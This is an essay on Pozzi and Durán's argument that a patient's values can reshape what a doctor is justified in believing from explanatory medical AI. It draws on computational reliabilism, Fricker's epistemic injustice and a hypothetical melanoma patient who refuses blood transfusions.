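# Giorgia Pozzi and Juan Manuel Durán on epistemic injustice in explanatory medical AI

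## The paper and the ideas it starts from

Medical machine learning uses programs that find patterns in large sets of patient data and apply them to new patients to diagnose a disease, estimate a risk or recommend a treatment. Philosophers ask what a doctor may believe based on a program's output, and why, which are questions of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. They also ask ethical questions about what the doctor may then do and who is responsible for a mistake. In *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, Pozzi and Durán (2024) argue that answers to the ethical questions can change the answers to the epistemological ones.

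Pozzi and Durán argue that a moral fact about a patient, such as her refusal of a certain treatment, can oblige her doctor to reassess an explanation that was sound on medical grounds alone. In their view, most writers on the ethics of AI rule this out because they let findings about knowledge shape moral conclusions but never the reverse. They also argue that when a medical system cannot take account of the patient's values, she loses her part in the decision, which wrongs her as a person who knows something relevant to it.

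Pozzi and Durán call the one-way approach the "informativeness account" because, on this approach, the epistemology of machine learning (the study of what a system's outputs entitle people to believe, and why) merely informs ethics. The word "informativeness" in the article's subtitle refers to this account, not to how much information an explanation contains. A typical argument of this kind is that because nobody can see how an algorithm reached its conclusion, people cannot meaningfully consent to what it does with their data. Pozzi and Durán accept such arguments but object to stopping there. They propose a "regulatory" relation, in which an ethical fact can require people to reassess an explanation or a belief.

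The journal *AI & Society* received the manuscript in September 2022, accepted it in January 2024 and published it online that year. The paper then appeared in volume 40, issue 2 (2025), pages 299–310, so the same text is cited as both Pozzi and Durán (2024) and Pozzi and Durán (2025). It is also chapter 3 of Pozzi's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, which she defended at Delft University of Technology on 11 April 2024. Jeroen van den Hoven supervised the dissertation and Durán co-supervised it.

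The article's ideas about explanation and reliability come largely from Durán's earlier papers, and its treatment of injustice is close to the rest of Pozzi's dissertation. Pozzi studied philosophy in Munich, concentrating on moral philosophy and later on the ethics of AI. Durán has a first degree in computer science from Córdoba and a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science and technology from Stuttgart, according to TU Delft's profile *juan manuel duran*. He received the Herbert A. Simon Award from the International Association for Computing and Philosophy for his work on the philosophy of computer simulations, as TU Delft announced in *Juan Durán wins prestigious Herbert Simon award*.

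### Opacity and explanation

Doctors often cannot follow the systems they use. Pozzi and Durán cite the philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition of this "epistemic opacity" is the usual one. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. A program can therefore be more opaque to the doctor than to the engineer who built it.

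Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, describe a stronger condition that expertise cannot remove. If someone halts a program in the middle of a run, no person or team could say what state it was in before the halt, what state it is in now, or what it would have done next. People remember too little, calculate too slowly and make too many errors. Durán and Jongsma set aside two other sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell had distinguished, corporate or state secrecy and users' lack of technical training. Disclosure could in principle remove the first and teaching the second, but a very large program would still be too large for people to survey.

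One popular remedy is to add a second program that makes the first interpretable. Durán and Jongsma think this only moves the problem to the second program. Suppose program A sorts moles into melanomas and other kinds, and program P shows how size, shape and colour led to A's classification. The user looks at P's heatmap or decision tree and believes she understands A. But P may ignore variables that matter or group the data in a biased way. She cannot survey P either, so she has no reason yet to think that P describes A correctly.

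The argument is strongest when P is itself a complicated program. If P is a short list of rules, the user can read all of it. She still needs evidence that the rules match A's behaviour, but someone can at least partly test that. So an interpretable add-on needs support of its own, but it can still be useful. Durán and Jongsma seem to recognise this late in the article, where they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. That is hard to reconcile with their abstract, which describes a route to trust that does not require transparency.

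Explaining an output is also different from seeing inside the system. A program that only classifies returns a label, such as "melanoma", with or without a probability. Explanatory machine learning adds reasons, which can vary greatly in quality. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) gives the example of LIME, a tool that estimates which features influenced a given prediction. If a program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME can flag sneezing and headache as counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. The doctor learns which features influenced the prediction, but not why the patient would have flu. Durán's chapter *Explainable Medical AI* (2025) makes a general distinction between how-explanations and why-explanations, and finds that the technical literature has mostly pursued how-explanations.

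Durán set out what a proper explanation needs in a 2021 article on scientific explanation in AI. As Pozzi and Durán summarise it, a *bona fide* explanation is well structured, answers a why-question, and delivers what they call epistemic goods, meaning that the doctor comes to understand the output and the output coheres with the larger body of medical belief. Their argument relies on an imaginary cancer system, and they deliberately stipulate that its explanations meet this standard. If a patient's values can unsettle an explanation with nothing medically wrong in it, the problem can't be blamed on poor explaining. However, the sample output they print, a few measurements of a mole with a cut-off, looks more like LIME's list than like an answer to a why-question.

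### Believing an output and acting on it

Durán uses computational reliabilism to explain why a doctor should believe a system that nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this position for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medicine. It descends from process reliabilism, the view, associated with Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. For example, if a program reliably calculates chemotherapy doses, medical staff may believe that a given dose is right without understanding how the program works. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the program, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of it. Developers verify and validate the program by comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data. They analyse its robustness to check whether a result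 reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of something such as a bad simplification. They also look at the history of successful and failed implementations and draw on expert judgement. In the formal version, the next results are more likely to be trustworthy if a reliable process produces them than if the earlier good results came by luck from an unreliable one.

That formula compares two probabilities but sets no threshold. How often the dosing program must be right before an oncologist relies on it surely depends on what a wrong dose does to a patient. A moral consideration is therefore already implicit here, although the 2021 article does not treat it as part of the epistemology.

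High accuracy alone does not make a system reliable in Durán's sense. His test case in *Beyond transparency* is a program by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that sorted more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals by facial features. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its score fell to about chance, which suggested that it had not just memorised the faces. Durán still argues that no one is entitled to believe its results, because criminality is a social and legal category and the program has no connection with accepted knowledge about it. He now sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, the use of sound scientific concepts and expertise, and whether scientific and other communities accept or reject a system after testing and debate.

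This is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. A critic could say that a classifier with a high enough hit rate meets that definition whatever its scientific basis. The better reply is probably the one Durán makes only in a footnote, where he wonders whether the classifier would score as well on a larger and more diverse set of faces. An algorithm can be reliable in one setting but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs came close to local clinicians' best diagnoses.

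Durán and Jongsma say that even when a system is reliable and a doctor is right to believe it, this justified knowledge is "necessary but not sufficient for normatively justifying physicians to act". In their example, a program detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately for safety's sake. Others, also for safety's sake, would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the same output and hold the same principle, so the output can't be used to decide which group is right.

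Patients also bring their own values. A program that ranks treatments by how long they extend life will poorly serve a patient who most wants to avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma propose that the system offer several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, and that doctor and patient discuss them and choose. They blame a lack of choice, not opacity, for the threat to patients' autonomy. On this view, the system supplies evidence and people bring in values afterwards.

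They describe the epistemology of algorithms as "prior to, and at the basis of" the study of their ethics. Three years later Pozzi and Durán decline to assume this priority, siding with Federica Russo and two colleagues, who had argued in 2023 that the two fields are equally important and intertwined. A change in the assumed setting largely explains why Durán changed his view. In 2021 the medical expert was central to the decision. In 2024 Pozzi and Durán consider systems that have removed her from that role, a condition they call epistemic displacement, and they cite American opioid risk scores as a real case. A doctor who can weigh a sound recommendation against her patient's wishes can leave ethics until after the system has produced its output. If she is in no position to override or adapt the recommendation, the patient's wishes will have no effect unless they are part of how the output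 itself is assessed.

Pozzi and Durán make the change unnecessarily hard to see. They cite Durán and Jongsma when they describe a doctor with a good explanation from the cancer system as morally justified in giving chemotherapy, but Durán and Jongsma reject that inference from belief to action in their 2021 article. The citation makes more sense if Pozzi and Durán are describing what the informativeness account would permit. Even then, Durán and Jongsma are an awkward example, because they put epistemology first but deny that it settles what a doctor should do.

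Durán now gives values a role in the theory of reliability too, holding that the weight of an indicator depends partly on non-epistemic values and goals. He also observes that programmers may build one concept of health into a system, such as normal biological measurements, and apply it to everybody. But he notes that a community that considers blood transfusion harmful would count a member who has received one as unhealthy. The patient in the 2024 article refuses a transfusion.

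### Epistemic injustice

The paper takes its other main set of ideas from the British philosopher Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). An epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in her capacity as a knower, a person who can gain knowledge and pass it on. Fricker distinguishes two forms.

In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about her social identity. In Pozzi's medical example, a woman reports her symptoms and her doctor dismisses the report because he thinks women tend to complain more than men. The dismissal may lead to a misdiagnosis, but it wrongs her even if the diagnosis is correct. Because the definition requires prejudice, a doctor who mistakenly doubts a patient on good evidence does not commit testimonial injustice.

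In hermeneutical injustice, a person cannot understand or convey her own experience because the shared concepts she needs are missing. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment before the term existed. For medicine, Pozzi and Durán draw on Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, who point to illnesses that are hard to put into words and to short appointments and standard protocols that leave little room for personal needs and values. A patient might know that her illness has changed how her body feels to her, but have no ordinary word for the change and only ten minutes with a doctor whose form has no question about it. This can happen without anyone in the room being prejudiced. It is less certain that the example is hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's strict sense, because she ties the notion to groups that others have excluded from shaping the shared concepts, and short appointments affect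 everybody. It fits only if ill people, as a group, have had too little say in how medicine describes illness.

Fricker wrote about dealings between people, and her first form of epistemic injustice does not easily apply to machines. Pozzi and Durán agree that a program holds no prejudices and think that saying otherwise is a category mistake. They therefore use another of Fricker's concepts, epistemic objectification, which means treating a person as a mere source of information, to describe the case of the patient whose wishes a program cannot register.

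## Why a patient's values should change what a doctor is justified in believing

Pozzi and Durán base their picture of the informativeness account mainly on one often-cited literature review, *The ethics of algorithms* (Mittelstadt et al., 2016), which sorts the worries scholars have raised about decision-making algorithms into six kinds. It focuses on algorithms whose behaviour is hard to predict or whose reasoning is hard to explain afterwards. Programs that recommend diagnoses and treatments to doctors belong to this class.

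### The map of algorithm ethics

Three of the six worries concern evidence. An algorithm's evidence is inconclusive when it rests on a correlation that may not be causal, so people who act on it may lack good grounds. It is inscrutable when nobody can see how the data led to the conclusion, and misguided when flawed data or technical constraints bias the result. Two more worries are normative, meaning they concern what is right or fair. These are unfair outcomes and "transformative effects", the ways algorithms change people's autonomy, privacy and sense of who they are. The remaining worry, traceability, is about finding out who is responsible when something goes wrong. Mittelstadt and colleagues treat it as partly epistemic and partly normative.

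Pozzi and Durán find two features in this map. The first, which they call "instrumentality", is that Mittelstadt and colleagues study defects in the evidence because these defects lead to ethical problems. The second, "autonomy", is that Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss unfairness and transformative effects without asking whether these should alter the assessment of the evidence. Pozzi and Durán accept instrumentality but want to abandon autonomy. They leave traceability out of the analysis, although they remark in a footnote that it too can run in one direction, from a system's opacity to a difficulty in assigning responsibility.

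Pozzi and Durán are right about instrumentality. Dina Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, also reads the map as tracing ethically bad outcomes to epistemic defects, and she defends the view that ethics depends on epistemology in this way. In one of Babushkina's examples, a person must decide whether to adopt an animal she cannot see, with only a program's estimate that it is a dog. The program has a high reported success rate, but it recognises wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs. Whether she can responsibly adopt the animal depends on what the estimate gives her reason to believe. Pozzi and Durán are therefore responding to a view that Babushkina does defend, though one can hold that view without denying that epistemology also depends on ethics.

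Pozzi and Durán's evidence for autonomy is thinner. They quote a remark by Mittelstadt and colleagues that ethical evaluation "can also focus solely on the action itself". This makes ethics independent of epistemology, but Pozzi and Durán need the converse, that epistemology is independent of ethics. They support that claim only by noting that Mittelstadt and colleagues never return to the evidence after discussing transformative effects. Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues updated the map in 2021 and, as Pozzi and Durán note, kept its method. But a literature review reports what other people have discussed, so a gap in it may only mean that few people had written on the subject.

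### The melanoma patient who refuses transfusions

In their counterexample, Pozzi and Durán imagine a cancer system called med+ML. It examines an image of a mole and reports an 89% chance of melanoma. Its explanation is that the mole is 98% asymmetrical and 8 mm long (a length under 6 mm would count as no melanoma). A doctor who accepts this comes to believe that the mole is cancerous. The system then recommends chemotherapy and gives a good explanation for it. Pozzi and Durán stipulate that the diagnosis is reliable and the treatment "accurate", and that the doctor is in no position to dispute either. On these assumptions, they say, she is justified in believing that chemotherapy is the best treatment and morally justified in giving it.

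Pozzi and Durán then add two complications. Chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which they attribute to blood loss, disrupted production of red cells in the bone marrow, and inflammation that leaves the body short of usable iron. Doctors can treat the anaemia with a blood transfusion, but this patient's values forbid her to accept one under any circumstances.

The case is medically a little odd, because surgeons normally cut out an early melanoma and chemotherapy is seldom the first choice, but this does not affect the argument. More importantly, the patient has refused transfusions but has not refused chemotherapy. Whether chemotherapy conflicts with that refusal depends on how likely she is to need blood, and on whether iron or drugs that stimulate red-cell production could replace a transfusion. Pozzi and Durán say only that the anaemia is frequent and that a transfusion can treat it, and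 then take chemotherapy itself to be contrary to her values.

Pozzi and Durán hold that the doctor may go on believing that chemotherapy is the best treatment "biologically speaking", because the system has analysed the patient's biological state correctly. But she may not believe that it is the best treatment overall for this patient, and she may not give it. They propose to "factor" the patient's values into the system so that it produces a new recommendation, perhaps surgery, with a new explanation.

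Pozzi and Durán think the doctor can't simply reject the recommendation, partly because they assume the system has displaced her. They also point out that without chemotherapy the cancer goes untreated. They describe this as a clash between the principle of non-maleficence and the principle of doing no harm. Those are the same principle, so they presumably mean a clash between the harm of violating the patient's values and the harm of leaving her ill. Rejecting the recommendation avoids the first harm but risks the second. The patient needs a different treatment, and a doctor who has come to depend on the system may not know of one.

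This is an example of the regulatory relation, which Pozzi and Durán state in two versions, one much stronger than the other. Early in the article they write that what a doctor should believe is "partially determined by an ethical feature" of the situation. In their final remarks they write that an ethical property regulates "what counts as a morally acceptable explanation". Hardly anyone would deny the later statement, since moral facts obviously bear on what is morally acceptable. Only the earlier statement, about belief, challenges the usual view of knowledge, and it is the one the melanoma case has to support.

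### Regulation, or one more fact?

An invented example with numbers helps to test this. Suppose a system scores treatments from 0 to 100 according to how well patients fare. Surgery scores 70 and never requires a transfusion. Chemotherapy scores 80 if the patient avoids severe anaemia, 70 if she gets it and receives a transfusion, and 20 if she gets it and does not. The chance of severe anaemia is 30%. The expected scores for chemotherapy are then:

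- with transfusion available: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 77
- with transfusion ruled out: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62

Chemotherapy scores seven points higher than surgery if the patient accepts transfusion, and eight points lower if the patient refuses it. The refusal reverses the ranking only if the chance of severe anaemia is above one in six. If the chance were 10%, chemotherapy without transfusion would score 74 and would still be the better choice.

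Ethics does not seem to have corrected any knowledge here. The patient's refusal changes neither the chance of anaemia nor the scores for each outcome. If she were instead allergic to a drug that chemotherapy patients often need, the doctor would likewise rule out that option and recalculate, and nobody would say that the allergy had regulated the epistemology of machine learning. Her reason for refusing a transfusion is moral, but her refusal is a fact that the doctor can know and use without sharing her values.

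One could also say that the question has changed. The system explained why chemotherapy is the best treatment for a tumour of this kind, given everything a hospital can normally do, and that explanation is still correct. But the doctor now wants to know which treatment is best for a patient who will not take blood, so she needs a different explanation. This description fits Pozzi and Durán's verdict very well, because they separate the belief about what is biologically best from the belief about what is best overall. The doctor keeps the first and gives up the second, which was always a different belief.

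The objection leaves out a moral premise. The example removed transfusion from the list of options as soon as the patient refused it, but the doctor could instead have treated the refusal as a penalty, deducting ten points, say, whenever she had to transfuse the patient against the patient's will. Chemotherapy would then score 74 and stay ahead of surgery. Pozzi and Durán mention in a footnote that some approaches in medical ethics do rank physical well-being above personal values. To rule transfusion out altogether, the doctor needs the moral principle that a competent patient's refusal is binding. The refusal is one more fact, but the authority she gives it does not come from medical evidence, so her belief about which treatment is best overall depends on a moral premise as well as on medical ones.

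That is a real result, but a modest one, because "best overall" is already a partly moral notion. A bolder conclusion would require the moral consideration to change what the doctor may believe about a purely medical matter. Philosophers of science have an argument of this kind, based on what they call inductive risk. The worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence someone needs before accepting a claim. Pozzi and Durán cite Heather Douglas, who is known for defending this argument, and could have applied it to their patient, but they don't. An 89% chance of melanoma may be enough to justify cutting out a mole but far too low to justify starting chemotherapy. The claim and the evidence are the same in both cases, but whether the doctor may accept the claim depends on how much harm an error would do. A sceptic can still reply that the doctor should believe the 89% figure in either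 case and let the harm affect only what she does. But that dispute would at least be about knowledge, whereas the patient's refusal has no bearing on whether she has melanoma.

Pozzi and Durán's best answer to the objection comes from their broad notion of health. If health includes moral and social considerations as well as biological measurements, then the "best treatment" is the one that is best overall, and a doctor who learns of the refusal is "epistemically justified to believe that chemotherapy is no longer the best treatment". In support, they cite the World Health Organization's definition, which includes mental and social well-being but does not mention moral values.

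The broad notion lets Pozzi and Durán treat the doctor's belief as a single belief that changes, which their argument requires. It also makes the change look ordinary. The doctor had reason to think chemotherapy best for this patient as long as she could assume that the patient, like most people, would accept a transfusion. Then she learned that the patient would not. Epistemologists call such information a defeater, and it can be about anything, including a mislabelled blood sample. If the doctor was not entitled to assume anything about the patient's values, she was never justified in the belief, and the original explanation was incomplete from the start.

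Pozzi and Durán give a subtler reply in another footnote. They concede that Mittelstadt and colleagues would not regard the epistemology of machine learning as free of values, since any explanation depends on which question somebody wants answered and what information they supply. But they think Mittelstadt and colleagues miss a "loop back", a way for ethics to reopen the epistemology after people have treated it as settled. This reply still works if we admit that the refusal is a fact and that the question has changed, because the patient's values revealed that the old question was the wrong one. If a hospital has a procedure for feeding moral information into the system's output but none for bringing it back when the output turns out to be unsuitable, the wrong question will stay in place. This seems right, and useful to people who design and buy such systems. However, it is a claim about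 when to reopen an inquiry, and someone with an entirely conventional theory of knowledge could accept it.

### What consent already settles

Pozzi and Durán also claim that, within the informativeness account, the doctor "remains epistemically and morally justified" in giving the chemotherapy. They infer this from the account's failure to specify how moral considerations should alter an explanation. But that omission does not make the treatment permissible. Doctors need a patient's informed consent, and a patient who refuses transfusions has not consented to a course of treatment that includes them. An ethicist would forbid it on that ground alone, without needing any epistemology of machine learning. She could even appeal to the sentence that Pozzi and Durán quote as evidence of autonomy, because transfusing this patient is wrong when the action is evaluated on its own, however good the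 explanation was.

However, the patient's refusal of consent only rules out a treatment, and the doctor must still decide how to treat her cancer. The regulatory relation is more useful here because it requires the doctor to look for a new recommendation and a new explanation. Even so, a system that showed its working might be enough. If it had listed surgery at 70 and chemotherapy at 77 with transfusion and 62 without, as in the invented example, the doctor could have chosen surgery when the patient refused transfusion, without consulting the system again. Durán and Jongsma proposed something similar in 2021, when they asked for several treatment options with their risks.

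### Building values into the system

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, called for much the same kind of system five years before Pozzi and Durán, though without a theory about ethics and epistemology. Pozzi and Durán do not cite the article. Its example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked cancer treatments for individual patients by disease-free survival. This ranking had a built-in assumption that living longer mattered most to every patient, which was not presented as an assumption. McDougall feared a return to paternalism, with the computer replacing the doctor as the one who knows best. She thought the patient's values should determine the ranking, and that discussing them after the list appeared was not enough. She called a system that could do this "value-flexible", and thought it might improve on ordinary practice by prompting doctors and patients to talk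 about what the treatment is for.

McDougall derives this demand from patients' autonomy and the ideal of shared decision-making, which suggests that the practical proposal in the 2024 article does not need its epistemology. A value-flexible system could, however, move surgery to the top of the list and still display reasons that concern only the tumour. Pozzi and Durán would also require the reasons to change, so that the doctor can see why surgery is best for this patient.

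In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci raised an objection to McDougall that also applies to Pozzi and Durán. He distinguishes evidence-based advice from the decision itself, and argues that respect for autonomy requires doctors to involve patients in the decision but not in producing the evidence. If a system mixed the patient's point of view into its calculations, its advice might become opaque and no longer purely medical, and then doctor and patient could not responsibly rely on it. Suppose that med+ML had recorded the patient's values wrongly, or that she later changed her mind about transfusions. A doctor who saw only "surgery" at the top of the list could not tell whether it ranked first because of the tumour or because of the record of her values.

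Di Nucci is not entirely consistent, since earlier in the same article he says that Watson must take personal values into account and is better placed to do so than overworked oncologists. McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she had described opportunities as well as risks and had not predicted an apocalypse. Di Nucci's worry about mixing is still a good one, but it applies much more to a system that blends values into a single score than to one that shows the ranking with and without the patient's refusal. Pozzi and Durán don't choose between these designs, and say that formalising a "flexible epistemology" needs more work.

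*Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI* (Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans, 2022), whose general outlook Pozzi and Durán endorse, would bring values in much earlier. Its framework, "epistemology-cum-ethics", is written from the designer's point of view. Russo and colleagues want people to examine the whole process behind an output, from design and implementation to use and assessment, and not only whether the output deserves trust. They also want non-experts to take part in the assessment. At each stage, everyone with a significant role should be able to inspect the values involved.

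Pozzi and Durán say their work differs from that of Russo and colleagues in three ways. First, they study one concrete setting, in which a system displaces doctors, while Russo and colleagues take a high-level view of the whole process. Second, they analyze the existing approach to show why it fails, while Russo and colleagues largely start from the premise that ethics and epistemology are disconnected. Third, they regard epistemology as normative, while Russo and colleagues, as Pozzi and Durán read them, treat explainability as epistemic and fairness as normative.

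The first two are differences of focus. The third is philosophical, but it establishes less than Pozzi and Durán suggest. Epistemology is certainly normative, since it concerns what people should believe, but it doesn't follow that its norms include moral ones. The rules of chess also govern what a player should do without being moral rules. For the melanoma patient, the timing of consultation may matter more, though Pozzi and Durán don't list it as a difference. Designers who followed Russo and colleagues and consulted patients early might well have learned that some people refuse blood, and med+ML would then have checked for this before recommending anything. Pozzi and Durán's patient speaks up only after the output has appeared. Designers can't foresee everything a patient may care about, so a hospital would need both early consultation and a way to reopen a recommendation.

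Pozzi's more recent work gives the patient's voice a more modest role. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the digestive tract. A program recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, which prevent clots but make bleeding more likely. The doctor would rather give no drugs and watch closely. The patient is worried about taking anticoagulants after bad experiences with them. Pozzi and colleagues count this worry as an additional reason for caution, but not one that overturns the program's recommendation by itself. They think the doctor might reasonably settle on a short course of the drug. The worry is partly medical history and partly preference, and the doctor can take it into account without first separating the two.

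In a footnote to this case, Pozzi and colleagues observe that accuracy is a suitable measure for a program's diagnoses but less so for its treatment recommendations. This may help the 2024 argument more than the refusal of blood does. A biopsy can show whether a mole was a melanoma, but no comparable test can show that chemotherapy was the right treatment, because that depends on how much weight someone gives to longer survival and to side effects. Pozzi and Durán passed over a judgement of this kind when they stipulated an "accurate" treatment and called it the best "biologically speaking". The invented scores also depend on one, since somebody had to decide that severe untreated anaemia deserves a 20. If a patient minded it less and gave it 50, chemotherapy without transfusion would score 71, just ahead of surgery. Her values would then have changed what the doctor should believe about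 her treatment, although she had refused nothing.

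## How a system that cannot take in a patient's values wrongs the patient

Transfusing the melanoma patient against her will would violate her right to refuse treatment. Pozzi and Durán think she is also wronged as a knower, even if she never receives the transfusion, because she shares knowledge that bears on her treatment and it makes no difference to what the system recommends.

### Informants and sources of information

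Miranda Fricker takes the distinction behind this claim, between informants and sources of information, from the philosopher Edward Craig. In 1990, Craig asked what use people in a "state of nature" would have for a concept of knowledge, and answered that they would need it to pick out good informants. An informant tells others what she knows, whereas a source of information is a state of affairs from which others can work something out. The same person can be both. A guest is an informant if she tells her host that it is raining, and a source if the host works this out from her dripping umbrella.

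Doctors constantly use patients as sources of information. A blood test shows that a patient is anaemic whether or not she says anything. Reading it does not wrong her, because she can still describe her symptoms, question the result and say what she wants. She becomes a mere source when other people use what they can learn from her body and leave no place for what she can tell them. She may refuse transfusions, for example, which a photograph of her mole cannot show.

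Fricker calls this reduction epistemic objectification and considers it the primary harm of testimonial injustice. It is part of the injustice itself, whatever its consequences, because it wrongs the speaker "in a capacity essential to human value". Secondary harms are the practical consequences, such as a misdiagnosis, or a conviction after a jury disbelieves an honest defendant. Crawford (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, points out that Fricker often describes the primary harm as a wrong, although either can occur without the other. Roughly, a harm sets back someone's interests, while a wrong violates a claim she has on other people. The melanoma patient might still get surgery and be no worse off, but on this view she would have been wronged.

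Suppose instead that a program guesses from the patient's records, perhaps from her religion, that she would refuse blood, and recommends surgery without anyone asking her. She gets a suitable treatment, so the secondary harm disappears. The primary harm remains, because the program derived her values from her data rather than from anything she said, just as it derived the diagnosis from a photograph. Pozzi and Durán describe the problem as med+ML's inability to "pick up on" the patient's values, but a program that guessed well would do that. Their argument needs the stricter requirement that the patient's own statement can change the recommendation.

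### How the patient's refusal comes to count for nothing

Pozzi and Durán argue that med+ML's way of producing its output involves a "vicious circularity", and that objectification follows from it. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Med+ML recommends chemotherapy and explains why, and the assessment of this output is fixed, so that new information about the patient cannot reopen it.
2. The patient says that she will not accept a transfusion.
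3. Med+ML has no means of taking her refusal into its explanation.
4. If the doctor consults the system again, it therefore returns the same recommendation, and the patient can only refuse again.
5. The doctor cannot act independently of the system.
6. What the patient says therefore makes no difference to the decision.
7. A patient whose data count but whose word does not is a mere source of information, which is epistemic objectification.

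The process is circular because the same exchange keeps repeating, not because any step assumes the conclusion. It can go on forever without producing a suitable treatment, or it can end in a procedure that violates the patient's values. Pozzi and Durán expect the repetition to wear down her confidence in herself as a knower. They add that ill people are already vulnerable to this because others often stereotype them as emotionally unstable or unreliable in their thinking.

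Step 6 is too strong as it stands. If the loop goes on for ever, the patient never receives chemotherapy, because she said no, so she has decided something very important. She can reject what the system proposes but can't influence its search for an alternative. This is still a serious complaint, especially for someone with cancer, but less serious than complete exclusion from the decision.

### Injustice without prejudice

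Fricker's concept requires prejudice. As Crawford explains, a stereotype is prejudicial in Fricker's sense if the person who holds it would keep it despite contrary evidence, often because of an emotional investment in it. Pozzi and Durán find no prejudice in their case, either in the program or in the doctor, who plays no active part between system and patient. They keep the effect Fricker described without requiring prejudice as its cause. Pozzi acknowledges in her dissertation that objectification by machine learning differs from the standard concept.

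Without the prejudice, it is harder to say why the exclusion is an injustice and not just a design fault. Most people would call it a bug if a hospital website rejected the apostrophe in O'Brien, even though the website also fails to register something the patient knows and returns the same error however often she types her name.

One way to fill the gap is to widen the notion of objectification, as in a proposal by Aidan McGlynn that Crawford discusses. McGlynn draws on Martha Nussbaum's list of ways to treat a person as a thing, which includes not only denying the person's agency but also using the person as a tool and regarding the person as interchangeable with others. The last of these describes med+ML rather well, since it would give the same advice to any patient with the same medical data. But Crawford objects that such treatment is often innocent. A traveller who overhears another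 passenger talking about the weather at their destination may care about the remark only because it helps him decide whether to book a taxi, yet he does not wrong the passenger. Likewise, a laboratory technician who handles a thousand blood samples as interchangeable wrongs none of the patients.

Crawford also doubts that Fricker's own examples involve mere sources. In one of them, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Herbert Greenleaf dismisses what his missing son's fiancée says by contrasting "female intuition" with facts. He is prejudiced and unfair, but he still regards her as someone with thoughts of her own. Med+ML has no way of receiving testimony, so the idea of a mere source fits the machine better than it fits the people for whom Fricker devised it.

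Crawford's alternative is more useful here. She adapts T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if other people could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. A hearer who discounts a woman's word out of prejudice could not justify this to her, because she could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. Crawford applies the test to prejudiced hearers, but it also works for hospitals. A patient would have little reason to reject a principle that lets a hospital use a program with no knowledge of patients' values, provided that the doctor asks about those values and can act on the answers. She would have a very strong reason to reject a principle that made the program's recommendation final and left her no other way to have her refusal considered. The hospital might answer that doctors who depart from the program make more mistakes. That could justify limits on overriding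 the program for medical reasons, but not limits on listening to a patient's refusal.

On this test, the website's error is just a bug as long as someone corrects the name when Ms O'Brien phones. It becomes a wrong if the hospital knows about the error, something important depends on it, and no one will correct it. Similarly, the missing input in med+ML is a design fault, and the injustice lies in deciding to rely on the system without giving patients another way to have their values considered. An advantage of this view is that it makes people answerable for the wrong, since it is hard to see how a program could owe anyone a justification.

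Herzog and Branford (2025), in *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine*, also describe an injustice that does not require a prejudiced hearer. They argue that decision-support systems risk structurally excluding patients and medical staff from processes that good practice needs, including discussion of what a patient values, what she regards as good health and how she might live with a disease. The melanoma case fits their description if the patient belongs to a religious minority that refuses blood, although Pozzi and Durán speak only of her personal values. A system that assumes everyone accepts transfusions will fail this minority every time, even though it works well for the majority. If designers and hospitals know this and do nothing, the pattern looks unjust even if none of them dislikes the minority. If nobody could have foreseen the patient's value,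 "design fault" seems the better description, at least until she tells someone about it.

### Could the doctor overrule the system?

In the fifth step of their argument, Pozzi and Durán assume, in a footnote, that the doctor cannot intervene independently of med+ML. Without this assumption, the loop would end as soon as the doctor heard the refusal and looked for another treatment. As in the melanoma case, they reply that the system has displaced the doctor, and that even if she rejected its advice, she might know of no other suitable treatment.

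Pozzi repeated both replies more cautiously in a blog post for the Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare Project, *Automated epistemic objectification in healthcare* (8 May 2024). She writes that doctors "may be" dependent on a system and unable in practice to override it, and that disregarding its advice "does not guarantee" that they will readily find something better. The patient "risks" objectification if the system cannot take in her values. This conditional claim is easier to defend than the article's unqualified claim that the case is objectification, but it leaves open how often the condition holds. The evidence on that comes mainly from opioid risk scores.

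Dependence on the system does not explain why a doctor would have to ignore a refusal. She would need to know more about the tumour than the system's output reflects to overrule med+ML on medical grounds, but she needs no knowledge of oncology to respect the patient's refusal. She can accept the system's output in full and still not order the chemotherapy. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, themselves endorse the view that patients have a right to determine their own care, in collaboration with clinicians. So dependence may prevent the doctor from replacing the recommendation, but it does not entitle her to carry it out against the patient's wishes.

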